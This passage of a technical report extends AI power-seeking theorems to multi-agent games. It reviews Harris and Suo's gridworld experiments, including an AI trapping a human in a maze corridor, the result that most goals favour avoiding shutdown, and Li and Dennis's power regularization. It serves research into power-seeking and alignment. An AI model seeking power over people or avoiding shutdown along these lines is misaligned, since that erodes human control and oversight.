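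The single-agent proofs use the fact that more options never hurt, which fails in general when other agents are present. In Chicken, for example, a driver can gain by throwing away the steering wheel and so giving up the option to swerve. The step still holds when the players' goals are exactly opposed, because giving a player more options can't lower the value that player can guarantee. This is enough to prove a power-seeking theorem for such games, and the proof is worked out here.

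Suppose player 1 chooses between actions a and a′, which lead to separate parts of the game that never return to the start. Player 2's reward is always the negative of player 1's, and both play optimally. Suppose also that deleting some of player 1's options after a leaves an exact copy of the game after a′. Let W(a, R) be the value of the game after a when player 1's goal is R, and let R* be R with the reward of each state after a′ swapped with that of its counterpart in the copy.

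Deleting some of player 1's options can't raise the value, so W(a, R*) ≥ W(a′, R). The same argument with the goals exchanged gives W(a, R) ≥ W(a′, R*). If a′ is the better action for goal R, then

W(a, R*) ≥ W(a′, R) > W(a, R) ≥ W(a′, R*)

Action a is therefore better for goal R*. Every goal for which a′ is better has its own partner for which a is better, so a is at least as good for most goals, in the same sense of "most" as before.

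If player 2 controls the extra options after a, the inequalities reverse and most goals favour a′. In the hostile Left/Right case, for example, deleting player 2's option to go to C leaves a single route to B, which for a patient player is a copy of the route to A.

A lone agent never needs to randomise, and Turner and colleagues count only deterministic policies. They also leave out options that are never strictly best for any goal, such as alternating between two states instead of staying in the better one. In a game, however, unpredictability can be valuable. In matching pennies against an opponent who knows player 1's strategy, always showing the same side is worth −1 to player 1, but tossing the coin is worth 0. Counting only the outcomes that player 1 can reach with certainty leaves out this benefit of randomising.

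### Teams with the same goal

If all the players have the same goal and a single planner controls them, their game is an MDP in which each action is a joint action. Garrido-Merchán traces this result to Craig Boutilier's 1996 work. The single-agent theorems then apply to the team as a whole.

The single-agent theorems may not apply to the individual members of a group. Garrido-Merchán describes a game in which two players with the same payoffs each choose one of three actions.

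| | Player 2: action 1 | Player 2: action 2 | Player 2: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: action 1** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Player 1: action 2** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Player 1: action 3** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A planner picks action 1 for both players and gets 10. If each player learns separately while the other is still trying actions at random, actions 1, 2 and 3 seem to be worth −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33 on average, so both players settle on action 3 and get 4.

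Suppose player 1 first chooses between playing this game (Right) and taking a guaranteed reward of 5 (Left). A team with a planner goes Right, while a player who expects the separate learners' result goes Left. Sharing a goal is therefore not enough to make player 2's options count as player 1's own.

### Retargetability in games

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem transfers to games most easily because its proof doesn't involve an environment. The theorem applies to any function that takes a parameter and returns a number for each of two sets of outcomes. In a game, the parameter can be player 1's goal, and the number can be the probability that play ends in a given set when the other players respond in a specified way.

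The three versions of the Left/Right example are all retargetable, but in different directions. If player 2 shares the goal, exchanging A with B or A with C turns any goal that favours Left into one that favours Right. If player 2 is hostile, the same two exchanges turn any goal that favours Right into one that favours Left, so the theorem gives a ratio of at least two to one for Left. If player 2 always goes to B, exchanging A and B turns goals that favour Left into goals that favour Right and vice versa, so the split is even.

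Turner and Tadepalli's rule of thumb for a single agent is that the agent is proportionally more retargetable towards a proportionally larger set of outcomes. Their theorem still holds in games, but the rule of thumb doesn't, because a set's size no longer determines which set the agent is more retargetable towards.

Another player can also prevent retargeting. If player 2 locks the only door on the right, play ends at A whatever player 1's goal is. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that more capable training methods are more retargetable, but more capable opponents could cancel this effect.

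### Can an equilibrium-selection rule be retargetable?

A rule that selects one equilibrium in every game would determine how the other agents respond. The rule would take the players' goals as its parameter, and we could check whether it is retargetable, as we would for any other decision-maker.

We can try this on a new version of the Left/Right example. After player 1 goes Right, the players each choose B or C at the same time. They have the same goal, and both get 0 if they choose differently. The rewards at A, B and C are 9, 6 and 3 in some order.

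| Selection rule | Value of going Right if B has 9 and C has 6 | Assignments that favour Right |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the equilibrium that is best for both | 9 | 4 of 6 |
| Always meet at B | 9 | 3 of 6 |
| Pick the equilibrium in which both randomise | 3.6 | 2 of 6 |

In the last equilibrium, each player chooses B with probability C/(B + C) and expects BC/(B + C), where the letters in the formulas stand for rewards. With rewards of 9 and 6, this expected reward is 54/15, or 3.6, which exceeds A's reward only if that reward is 3. The players' goals, the available terminals and the rules are the same in all three rows, so the selection rule alone determines whether most goals favour Right. All three selection rules are retargetable, but the last is retargetable towards the smaller set.

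To support a general theorem, a rule would need to return a definite result for every goal in an orbit. It must not depend on the names of the states, so that an exact copy of a game has the same result. Giving player 1 more options must also never lower player 1's result. The proof for exactly opposed goals then works word for word, with W as the result the rule selects.

Some rules select a single equilibrium. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 procedure, which filters the equilibria by efficiency, symmetry and risk until one remains. One game in *General Social Agents* had 10,051 symmetric equilibria. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, derive selection rules from general axioms and explain why a solution may need to be a set of equilibria rather than one. A set would still be enough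 here if all its equilibria led to the same outcome.

The third property is the hardest to satisfy. In Chicken, if player 1 can't swerve, the only equilibrium gives player 1 a payoff of 4, so a rule with this property must give player 1 at least 4 when both options are available. The same reasoning applies to player 2, but no outcome gives both players 4, so no equilibrium-selection rule can have the property for every player in every game. A rule that treats the players alike has to select the equilibrium in which both randomise, where each player gets 2 but would get 4 without the option to swerve.

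An equilibrium-selection rule can be a retargetable decision-maker in a particular game, but we have to check each game separately. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves that, even with a single agent, no suitable notion of power ranks every pair of options.

### Games that last many rounds

If the other players' policies are fixed and stationary, they induce an MDP for player 1, and player 1's POWER in a state is the single-agent POWER of that state in this MDP. In this case, the extension to stochastic games that Stavrianos and Turner planned is already available.

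Private goals make the single-agent theorems harder to apply. If player 2's behaviour depends on a goal that player 1 can't see, that goal acts like a hidden part of the state. Suppose the doorkeeper is equally likely to always obey or always do the opposite. Player 1 can't tell which, so either request has a 1/2 chance of being obeyed, and POWER at the fork is 1/2. If player 1 can first watch the doorkeeper deal with someone else, it learns the doorkeeper's type and its POWER rises to 2/3. Watching adds no terminal states, so a theorem that compares sets of reachable states doesn't capture the gain. Turner and Tadepalli wrote that they did not see how to apply their theorem to partially observable MDPs with infinitely many states. Games with hidden goals lead to similar problems, because player 1's beliefs can take infinitely many values.

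When interests partly conflict, there is also no obvious replacement for the optimal value. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a state in which player 1 gets 9 if both players choose their first action, and player 2 gets 9 otherwise. A single-agent calculation would use player 1's best outcome, which is 9. But player 2 always chooses its second action in equilibrium, so player 1 gets 0.

Equilibrium values may not be enough to determine how agents act in equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán reports a 2005 proof by Martin Zinkevich and colleagues that two games can have the same value for every joint action in every state, yet each have a single stationary equilibrium that differs from the other's. In an MDP, such values are enough to find an optimal policy. A power-seeking theorem for general stochastic games would need to use more than the values of states and actions.

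A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no paper that proves a power-seeking theorem for stochastic games. The search did not cover forum posts, where Stavrianos and Turner published their result. Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, has two chapters on power-seeking and one on a game between a human and an AI, but none on POWER in games.

More recent overviews also list single-agent results. Thorstad writes that all but one of the power-seeking theorems he cites build on Turner and colleagues' model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes power-seeking as "proven or measured" in settings where proof and measurement are possible, but the proofs it discusses involve only a single agent.

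The closest theorem the search found is in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studies agents that trade off their task reward against a penalty for power. The penalty makes an agent's payoff depend on the strategies themselves, so the usual proof that an equilibrium exists no longer works. The paper proves that one still exists in every finite game of this kind, for any size of penalty. It doesn't show that agents with most goals would seek power if the penalty were removed.

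In the table below, the entries for fixed players follow directly from published theorems, while most of those for responsive players are worked out in this report.

| Single-agent result | Condition | Others' policies are fixed | Others respond to the agent's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with more options have at least as much POWER for most goals | One set of options contains a copy of the other | Holds if the copy exists in the induced MDP | Can reverse: POWER is 1/3 at the fork and 1/2 at A if player 2 is hostile |
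| Most goals favour the action that leads to more options | A copy exists, and the agent can't reach either set by another route | Holds if both conditions are true in the induced MDP | Can reverse; holds against an exact opponent if the extra options are the agent's own |
| Agents that maximise average reward tend to end up in the larger set of final states | The larger set contains a copy of the smaller, with no overlap with other final states | Holds for the final states that the others leave within reach | Can reverse if an opponent chooses the final state |
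| Most goals favour avoiding shutdown | The agent can reach several other lasting states | Holds if the others leave such states within reach | Can reverse: a hostile player 2 makes shutdown better for 2/3 of goals |
| More options never lower the attainable value | The old options keep their effects | Holds | Fails in Chicken; holds for the agent's own options against an exact opponent |
| Retargetable decision-makers favour the larger set for most parameters | Permuting the parameter reverses each preference for the smaller set | Holds | Holds for the players' combined behaviour, but the favoured set may be the smaller one |
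| An action with higher POWER can be optimal for fewer goals | One counterexample is enough | Holds | Holds, since the other players may have no influence |

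## Does a dominant AI reduce a human's POWER when their goals are unrelated?

The constant-sum theorem doesn't cover an AI whose goal is unrelated to a human's, because such an AI isn't the human's opponent. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo studied this case in small simulated worlds for their 2022 series of posts, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, while at Gladstone AI, an AI safety company that Harris co-founded. They wanted to know whether AIs that learn faster than humans will compete with humans by default.

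In the experiments, the AI tended to have high POWER in the situations where the human had low POWER, even when their goals were unrelated. A small calculation suggests that much of this effect comes from the kind of goals the agents were given.

### The procedure

Each world is a gridworld, a set of connected cells in which an agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. A human and an AI move at the same time. A joint state is a pair of positions, one for each agent, and a goal assigns a reward between 0 and 1 to every joint state. Both agents are simple programs, and the "human" differs from the AI only in when it learns. As Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, describe it, the procedure has five steps:

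1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for the human and one for the AI. The distribution they come from determines how closely the two goals are related.
2. Let the AI choose among its available moves at random, with equal probabilities, and compute the human's optimal policy in that world.
3. Freeze the human's policy and compute the AI's best response to it.
4. Compute how much discounted reward each agent can expect from every joint state when both follow these policies.
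5. Repeat this for many pairs of goals and average the results.

The second step represents a human alone in nature, before anyone has built the AI. Humans learn much faster than nature evolves, so nature seems to stand still while they learn. Harris and Suo assume that a powerful AI would outpace humans in the same way, so the human seems to stand still while the AI learns. The AI is dominant in this sense. This order also avoids having to choose among several equilibria.

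The two measures are

POWER_H(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_H(s) − R_H(s)]

POWER_A(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_A(s) − R_A(s)]

The subscripts H and A stand for the human and the AI. V_H(s) is the human's expected discounted reward from joint state s when the human follows its frozen policy and the AI follows its best response. V_A(s) is the AI's expected reward under the same two policies. E averages over the pairs of goals. The human's frozen policy is optimal only against an AI that moves at random, so the human's POWER measures how well these policies serve a range of goals after the AI has adapted to them.

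These are the formulas from the technical appendix. In the main text, the human's formula subtracts the AI's reward R_A(s) instead of R_H(s), which appears to be a slip. This doesn't affect the averages in these experiments, because both rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and so average 1/2.

### Nine cells

The smallest world is a three-by-three grid. The agents can share a cell and can't block each other, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states.

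Harris and Suo first gave both agents the same goal. The human then has more POWER in the centre than in a corner, because more cells are close by, and more POWER when the AI is in the centre. The AI's position matters more than the human's. The human's POWER is 0.9206 when the human is in a corner and the AI is in the centre, but 0.9139 when they swap places. The AI will use its options for the shared goal, and will do so better than the human because its policy is up to date.

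The AI's POWER equals the human's in each of the 81 states. Harris and Suo point out that this follows from the set-up, since two agents that always receive the same reward at the same time must have the same expected total reward.

The two goals are then drawn independently, so knowing one gives no information about the other. The human still has more POWER in the centre, but now it has less when the AI is in the centre. The human's POWER is highest when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, lower when both are in the centre, and lower still in the example where the human is in a corner.

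The AI also has the most POWER when it is in the centre, so moving it there raises its POWER and lowers the human's. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs is about −0.5, although their rewards are uncorrelated. Harris and Suo call this instrumental misalignment by default, because the agents disagree about which states are useful even though their goals do not systematically conflict. They conclude that two such agents will, in expectation, compete.

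### Conflict without contact

A footnote by Harris and Suo explains how the AI can reduce the human's POWER even though their goals are unrelated and neither can block the other's movement. Every joint state has its own randomly drawn reward, so the human's reward for standing in a given cell depends on where the AI is standing. Whenever the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards. For example, the top left cell may be the human's favourite while the AI is in the centre and one of the human's least favourites once the AI has moved one step.

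We can see how this lowers the human's POWER in a simpler case, which Harris and Suo do not discuss. Suppose both agents care only about the next step, and the human can choose between two cells. If the AI has to stay where it is, there are two possible joint states, and the human picks the one with the higher reward. The human's expected reward is then the average of the higher of two uniform draws, which is 2/3, or 40/60.

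Now suppose the AI can also choose between two cells, so there are four possible joint states. The human learned against an AI that moves at random, so the human chooses the cell with the higher average reward over the AI's two positions. Averages vary less than single draws, so the better of two averages is usually lower than the better of two single draws. The human's expected reward is 37/60.

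The AI then learns to choose the cell that is best for itself. Its rewards are unrelated to the human's, so this choice is no better or worse for the human than a coin toss. The human still expects 37/60.

| | AI has one cell | AI has two cells |
|---|---|---|
| Human's expected reward, unrelated goals | 40/60 | 37/60 |
| AI's expected reward, unrelated goals | 30/60 | 40/60 |
| Human's expected reward, identical goals | 40/60 | 47/60 |

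When the goals are unrelated, giving the AI a second option helps the AI and lowers the human's POWER by 3/60. The drop is the same whether the AI has learned anything or still moves at random. It happens because the human can't predict the AI's move, and the human's POWER would return to 40/60 if the human could see that move before choosing its own.

The same calculation works for the full grid. Counting the option to stay, an agent has three options in a corner, four on an edge and five in the centre. If both agents care only about the next step, their POWERs are approximately as follows.

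| | AI in a corner | AI on an edge | AI in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's POWER in a corner | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Human's POWER on an edge | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Human's POWER in the centre | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| AI's POWER, wherever the human is | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The correlation over all 81 joint states is about −0.6, close to the −0.5 in the experiment, which also counts later rewards. So this simple model reproduces instrumental misalignment by default without giving the AI any advantage from training. All the human's figures in the table would be the same if the AI were untrained and moved at random.

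The correlation compares states within a world that already contains the trained AI. A negative value means that states that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. The correlation doesn't show whether the AI's learning made the human worse off, because that would require a comparison with a world where the AI is still untrained. With longer horizons the two worlds can differ, because the AI's moves then depend on how the human will respond over many steps, and so indirectly on the human's goal.

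The conflict also disappears if each agent's reward depends only on its own cell and neither agent can block the other. Each agent's POWER is then the same wherever the other stands. The human's POWER and the AI's POWER therefore have zero correlation over all pairs of positions, for any grid and any discount rate.

Real goals lie somewhere between these cases. People care where others are and what they do, but usually less than they care about their own situation, and their preferences don't all change whenever a neighbour moves. The −0.5 therefore describes agents who care unusually strongly about each other's positions.

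### The AI is nearly indifferent to the human's position

In the experiment, as in the table above, the AI's POWER hardly depends on where the human is. Harris and Suo attribute this to the AI's ability to exploit the human's frozen policy almost perfectly. In the one-step model, the AI knows which cell the human will go to and picks the best of its own options, so its POWER depends only on how many options it has. The human doesn't know which cell the AI will go to. Harris and Suo saw this pattern fairly often in their experiments, but not always.

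The conflict in the nine-cell grid is therefore one-sided. The human would be better off if the AI had less room to move, but the AI has almost nothing to gain from restricting the human. The word "competition" doesn't quite fit, because it suggests that each side tries to limit the other.

Harris and Suo also distinguish their measure from the broader idea of instrumental convergence. Two friends playing the building game Minecraft together may have positively correlated POWERs, since both benefit from what they build. But they can still compete over particular resources, because if one mines a block of gold, the other can't. So two agents' POWERs can be positively correlated over all states even if the agents conflict in some of them.

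### How much must the goals have in common?

The correlation between the POWERs rises from −0.5 for unrelated goals to 1 for identical goals, so it must be zero somewhere in between. To find where, Harris and Suo gave the agents identical goals with probability c and drew their goals independently otherwise. The correlation between the agents' rewards is then c.

POWER changes linearly with c under this scheme. It is an average over pairs of goals, and c only determines how many of the pairs are identical, so for every state

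POWER at c = c × POWER with identical goals + (1 − c) × POWER with unrelated goals

In a plot of the human's POWER against the AI's, each state moves along a straight line at constant speed as c goes from 0 to 1. Turner pointed this out to Harris and Suo.

The correlation between the POWERs is not linear in c. Its sign is the sign of the covariance, which we can get by multiplying out the formula above for both agents:

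covariance = c² × V + c(1 − c) × X + (1 − c)² × N

V is the variance across states of the POWER that the agents share when their goals are identical, and it is positive. N is the covariance between their POWER when their goals are unrelated, and it is negative here. X combines the covariances between each agent's POWER in the unrelated case and their shared POWER. The overall covariance is negative when c is small because N outweighs the other terms. In the nine-cell grid, it reaches zero when c is about 0.2.

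All three quantities depend on the grid, so the threshold of 0.2 may not hold in other worlds. The one-step example, in which each agent has two cells, gives a related threshold. Giving the AI a second option changes the human's expected reward from 40/60 to 37/60 if their goals are unrelated and to 47/60 if they are identical, so the human gains from that option only if c is above 0.3.

Harris and Suo interpret their threshold as the alignment effort a human must make just to overcome instrumental misalignment. They say other experiments, whose data they did not publish, also suggest that goals must be somewhat positively correlated to keep one agent's freedom from interfering with the other's. But they warn that the shape of the curve depends strongly on how they mixed the goals.

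In this scheme, a value of 0.2 means there is a one in five chance that the AI has exactly the human's goal and a four in five chance that its goal is unrelated. An AI that always shares a little of the human's goal could have the same reward correlation but a very different effect on the human's POWER.

The correlation between rewards is also a poor measure of alignment in general. An AI's highest rewards could coincide with the human's lowest, even if the two agree about nearly everything else. Suppose a hundred outcomes are worth 0 to 99 to the human, and the AI assigns the same values except that it gives 100 to the outcome the human values at 0. The correlation is 0.94, but an AI that can reach every outcome will choose the human's worst one. Harris and Suo consider a correlation coefficient useless as an alignment metric for real applications, and use it only to illustrate their ideas.

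### A maze

Harris and Suo also built a larger world, a maze of 31 cells on a seven-by-seven grid. Its corridors, junctions and dead ends give the agents different numbers of options. The experiments kept the agents' goals unrelated and varied how far ahead the agents look and whether they can share a cell.

| Discount rate γ | Can the agents share a cell? | Correlation between their POWERs |
|---|---|---|
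| 0.1 | yes | −0.54 |
| 0.1 | no | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | yes | −0.32 |
| 0.99 | no | −0.45 |

The correlation is negative in all four cases, so the agents are instrumentally misaligned by default. When γ is 0.1, the next step accounts for 90% of POWER, and an agent's immediate options matter most. The human has the most POWER when it is at a junction and the AI is at a dead end. In one of Harris and Suo's examples, the human stays in the same place, and its POWER is 0.680 when the AI is in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI is at a junction.

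The one-step model gives similar numbers. If the human has four options and only the next step counts, the human's POWER is about 0.67 when the AI is in a corridor with three options and about 0.65 when it is at a junction with four.

At a discount rate of 0.99, an agent's position in the maze as a whole matters more than nearby junctions. Harris found in single-agent experiments that POWER concentrates in a few central states as the agent looks further ahead. He thought this hinted that far-sighted agents would compete more, since they would value the same few places, but he drew no firm conclusion. The maze results don't support this when the agents can share cells, and so can both occupy the centre. The correlation is then weaker at 0.99 than at 0.1.

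### When the agents can't share a cell

Next, Harris and Suo added the simplest physical interaction they could think of, a rule that the two agents can never be in the same cell. An agent in a corridor now blocks it, so the other has to go around. This leaves 930 joint states instead of 961, since 31 would put both agents in one cell.

This changes the short-sighted example above. When the AI is in the corridor, it is next to the human, who can no longer move that way. The human's POWER in that state falls from 0.680 to 0.640, below the 0.651 the human has when the AI is at the junction. Both agents have less POWER when they are next to each other, and this shared interest in being apart makes the correlation less negative, −0.45 instead of −0.54.

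Harris and Suo describe the change as the agents collaborating to avoid one another, and as a reduction in misalignment. But the human has lost POWER in the corridor example, so the milder correlation does not show that the rule is good for the human. Similarly, two people afraid of colliding in a narrow passage both want to avoid a collision, but they would both prefer a wider passage.

For far-sighted agents, the same rule makes the correlation more negative, from −0.32 to −0.45, because the AI can use it to trap the human. If the human is in the dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze and the AI reaches the entrance first, the human can't get out. In the states where the AI is two steps from closing the corridor, the human has much less POWER in the two cells where the AI could trap it. The AI's POWER is highest in these same states.

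A likely reason the AI benefits from trapping the human is that its rewards also depend on both agents' positions. Its goal is unrelated to the human's, so it gains nothing from the trapping itself. But if it can keep the human in the corridor or let it out, it has some control over the human's half of the joint state, and it can use that control for whichever of its goals call for it.

To trap the human, the AI must stand at the entrance and give up its own freedom to move. A commenter asked whether an agent could gain POWER by giving up options, like a buyer who publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000 for a car. Harris replied that the AI in the maze prefers keeping its own options open to constraining the human's, but that it values being able to constrain them. In his view, whether such a commitment is worth carrying out depends on the context. A driver in Chicken who can still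 throw away the steering wheel is in a similar position.

### Why only far-sighted agents block the corridor

When Harris and Suo tried different discount rates, signs of the blocking strategy appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9. At lower rates, the AI's POWER was not visibly higher in positions from which it could trap the human. The change surprised them, and they list such shifts as a topic for future research. They report it as an anecdote, without publishing the data.

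Blocking needs a long horizon because moving to the entrance takes time and leaves the AI in a place it may not otherwise like, while the benefit of controlling where the human can go builds up over many later steps. In the formula for POWER, rewards more than k steps away contribute a share of γ^k. For k = 10, this share is practically zero if γ is 0.1, about 35% if γ is 0.9 and about 90% if γ is 0.99.

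It's less clear why the change is abrupt. For any one pair of goals, the AI's best policy switches at the discount rate where the later benefit first outweighs what the AI gives up for it. POWER averages over many pairs of goals with different switching points, so it changes continuously, and "abrupt" describes how quickly the pattern becomes visible on a map of POWER values. Harris and Suo saw this in one maze with one suitable corridor, and they do not know how common such changes are.

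The corridor is still stronger evidence of competition than the correlations in the other experiments, because the human's POWER falls and the AI's rises for the same reason, which is something the AI could do to the human. But the rewards depend on joint states, so the result may not carry over to an AI that cares only about its own position. Such an AI would have no reason to control where the human is, except to keep the human out of its way.

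### A human who never adapts

The human in the model never learns that the AI has changed, however badly the human's habits work out. A commenter on Harris and Suo's second post doubted that AIs would learn so much faster than humans in the short term. Harris agreed that the setting is a useful model of the limiting case, and "not really so in the transient case". While humans still notice and respond to what AIs do, the model probably understates human POWER. In the two-cell example, a human who can see the AI's move in time loses nothing, which gives an idea of the size of this error.

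The human's habits also depend on how the AI behaved before it was trained. In every published experiment, the untrained AI moved at random. Harris and Suo found in early tests that this choice affected the results fairly strongly, and that the human tended to be less robust to the AI's adaptation if the untrained AI had followed a fixed, predictable policy instead. This is plausible, because a human who learns beside a random AI encounters it in every kind of position, while one who learns beside a predictable AI is unprepared for it to behave differently. They published no data on this either, but suggested studying the effect systematically.

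Another commenter wondered about chess, where players gain a kind of power by controlling the centre. Both players have the single goal of winning, and a central position lets them respond to whatever the opponent does. Harris conceded that the definition is not very informative about two equal opponents, but he suspected that a simpler experiment would still work, in which one side moves at random and the other has a range of goals concerning the pieces on the board. The second side would probably have high POWER in states where its pieces can move freely.

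### What the agents know

Both agents also see the whole joint state, and the AI knows the human's policy completely. One reader asked about two agents who want to build exactly the same house but can't tell what the other is thinking. Each might decide that it has to survive to make sure the house turns out right, and so start gathering resources and protecting itself. They could end up fighting over resources even though their goals are identical.

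Harris called this another weakness of the model. The AI faces no uncertainty about the human because it learns against a known policy, and the human faces none about the AI because it doesn't consider that the AI exists. Agents with identical goals have identical POWER whatever they know, since they receive the same rewards. But they could still fight, because two agents with equal POWER in every state can both have very little of it if they act on wrong beliefs about each other.

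### Existence proofs and bolder claims

Harris and Suo sampled every reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They note that real rewards are sparser and often follow power laws, where a few outcomes matter far more than the rest. Under such a distribution, the human's choice might depend on a single valuable joint state, and whether the AI's freedom helps or harms the human would depend on how often the AI is in the position that state requires.

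They describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation. The posts cover a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They believe instrumental misalignment by default is fairly robust, but say they could be wrong and that it would be good news if they were. They would particularly like to find settings where it doesn't occur, because these might contain hints about how to align AI.

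Other descriptions of the work were less cautious. Edouard Harris wrote in the introduction to the series that it is direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis, at least in the settings they looked at. His co-founder, Jeremie Harris, called it "the first experimental demonstration of power-seeking in AI" in *New Research*, a summary of a podcast episode with Edouard. Jeremie also concluded that preventing competition between humans and advanced AI may require designing AI systems with extreme precision.

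The experiments do not support claims this strong. The agents' policies come from value iteration, which calculates the optimal policy of a fully known MDP, so the results concern optimal play on small grids and not the behaviour of any trained AI system. The published figures show how much POWER the agents have in each state, not whether they move towards states with more of it. The correlation also counts all joint states equally, including those the agents would hardly ever visit. If anything, the threshold of 0.2 suggests that modest alignment is enough to remove the average conflict in the nine-cell grid, though it is weak evidence for or against the need for precise alignment.

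### POWERplay

On 24 October 2022, Gladstone AI released the code for the experiments as POWERplay, a set of Python tools that estimate an agent's POWER in every state of an MDP. The tools handle either a single agent or a human and an AI in the arrangement described above. One function reproduces any figure from the three posts, and much of the 500 MB download is finished results for comparison. The company expected that a graduate student with some Python experience could start reproducing the experiments within an hour and have new results within a week.

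The code makes some of the questions above easy to test. A researcher could replace the untrained AI's random policy, draw rewards from a power law or let each agent's rewards depend only on its own cell. In replies to readers, Harris suggested adding a "death" state that an agent enters after a fixed number of turns, to see whether POWER falls over a lifetime as options run out. He also suggested plotting an agent's POWER along its path. He expected POWER to rise while the agent moves to a central place and to fall as it commits to its goal.

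Nobody seems to have published such experiments. Two web searches and a preprint search, none of them exhaustive, found no independent replication of Harris and Suo's results and no later study that uses POWERplay. The *Power Seeking (AI)* topic page on the forum LessWrong lists the announcement of the code with no comments.

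## Can one agent weaken another when their goals do not conflict?

In Harris and Suo's maze, the AI could trap a human whose goal was unrelated to its own. Other researchers have studied agents with even less reason for conflict, because they all receive the same reward or because each can reach its goal without stopping the others. One agent can still weaken another in both settings.

### Power to and power over

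"Power" can mean the ability to achieve one's own goals ("power to"), which POWER measures, or the ability to change what happens to somebody else ("power over"). A caretaker who holds the only key to a theatre can't stage a play, but can prevent everyone else from staging one. Even a caretaker who is friends with the actors and always opens the door on time has this power over them.

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Adam Oberman defines power differently for the two players in a game between a human and an oracle that can only send messages. The human's power is the value they can guarantee. The oracle's power is how far it can move events from the course they would take if the human followed their usual habits, so the ability to cause damage counts as power. Oberman argues that a single definition can't work for both players, because it would either count what the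 human achieves alone as the oracle's power or miss a message whose only effect is to remove options.

### How much can a co-player cost an agent?

When Michelle Li and Michael Dennis presented *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* in 2023, they knew of no earlier work on power among agents trained with neural networks. They thought extending the single-agent measures to several agents was promising, but they wanted a measure they could use in training immediately, so they chose how much one agent can lower another's reward.

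Their measure, 1-step adversarial power, compares two futures for agent i. In one, everyone follows their current policies. In the other, co-player j makes whichever move is worst for i, once, and then returns to its policy. With V_i for agent i's expected reward,

power of j over i = V_i(everyone follows their policy) − min V_i(j plays a once, then follows its policy)

The minimum is over j's possible actions a. POWER maximises over an agent's own actions while the others' policies stay fixed, whereas adversarial power minimises over a co-player's action while the agent's own policy stays fixed. Both take a strategy profile as input.

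The measure compares how j's different actions affect i, so if i loses 10 whatever j does, j has no power over i.

Li and Dennis describe a group of workers who can each make a product alone or form a faster assembly line. They all want the same output, but on the assembly line each worker can bring production to a halt. To discourage this kind of dependence, Li and Dennis give each agent a new objective:

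task reward − λ × (co-players' power over the agent, added up over all steps)

With several co-players, the method averages their powers. The number λ (lambda) sets how much reward an agent will give up to be less exposed.

In one game, two players each either choose a level of caution, from A to E, or attack. An attacker always gets 0, so neither player gains by attacking. If both choose A, each gets 3, the highest reward in the game, so their interests don't conflict.

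| Action | Reward if the other doesn't attack | Reward if the other attacks | Other player's power | Best choice if λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 5 | below 0.2 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.4 to 0.67 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 to 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | above 1 |

POWER doesn't distinguish between these choices. As long as the other player doesn't attack, a player's best attainable reward is 3, whichever action it actually chooses.

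### Does an equilibrium exist?

Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium doesn't cover payoffs that include this penalty. Li and Dennis therefore replace the penalty with an adversary who, with probability p, takes over one co-player for a single randomly chosen step. They argue that if p equals λ, the new game gives every policy the same value as the penalised game, so an ordinary equilibrium of the new game is also an equilibrium of the penalised one.

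The argument holds exactly for a one-step game. In a game with T steps and no discounting, the adversary attacks at only one step, so the expected loss is p/T times the total adversarial power, not p times. The theorem also allows any λ, but a probability can't exceed 1.

We can repair the result for any λ ≥ 0 if each player only has to choose well in the current state, taking later play as given. The penalised payoff is then concave in the player's own randomised choice, meaning that mixing two choices is worth at least the average of their separate values. A standard extension of Nash's theorem covers such payoffs, and working backwards from the last step gives an equilibrium for the whole game.

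Li and Dennis's definition is stricter because it requires a single policy to be the best possible from every state. Such a policy may not exist. Suppose two players each get 10 unless player 2 makes a mistake, after which they play the game in the table with λ at 0.5. At the start, player 1's best plan is to play A after a mistake, since that limits how much the mistake reduces its task reward. But once the mistake has happened, C is the better choice.

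Li and Dennis noticed that this conflict matters in practice. If agents counted the penalty only from the starting state, they would become *more* trusting after a co-player had failed, and would go back to the assembly line. Li and Dennis therefore apply the penalty afresh in every state.

### Two ways of training

Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR) exposes an agent to harmful actions by its co-player during training. At each step, with probability λ, an adversary replaces the co-player's action with the one it expects to hurt the agent most. The agent otherwise learns in the usual way.

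Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) subtracts λ times the co-player's adversarial power from the agent's reward at every step, without changing the co-player's behavior. The agent therefore receives information about the danger at every step, whereas under SBPR it may rarely see an attack if λ is small. PRIM requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try a different action.

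In the small games, both methods found the best action for every λ that Li and Dennis tried between 0 and 1. They then used a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two cooks share all rewards. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and a soup needs three of the same ingredient. A shared pot stands between them, and each cook also has a private pot further away.

Within the time limit, the cooks can make seven soups on an assembly line, eight if both use their private pots, and nine if one uses the shared pot and the other uses a private pot. But in the last arrangement, the cook using the private pot walks past the shared one and could drop the wrong ingredient into it, which nobody can take out.

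In a second version, mixing the ingredients causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. Li and Dennis set λ to 0.25 in the first version and 0.0001 in the second, and trained each method five times.

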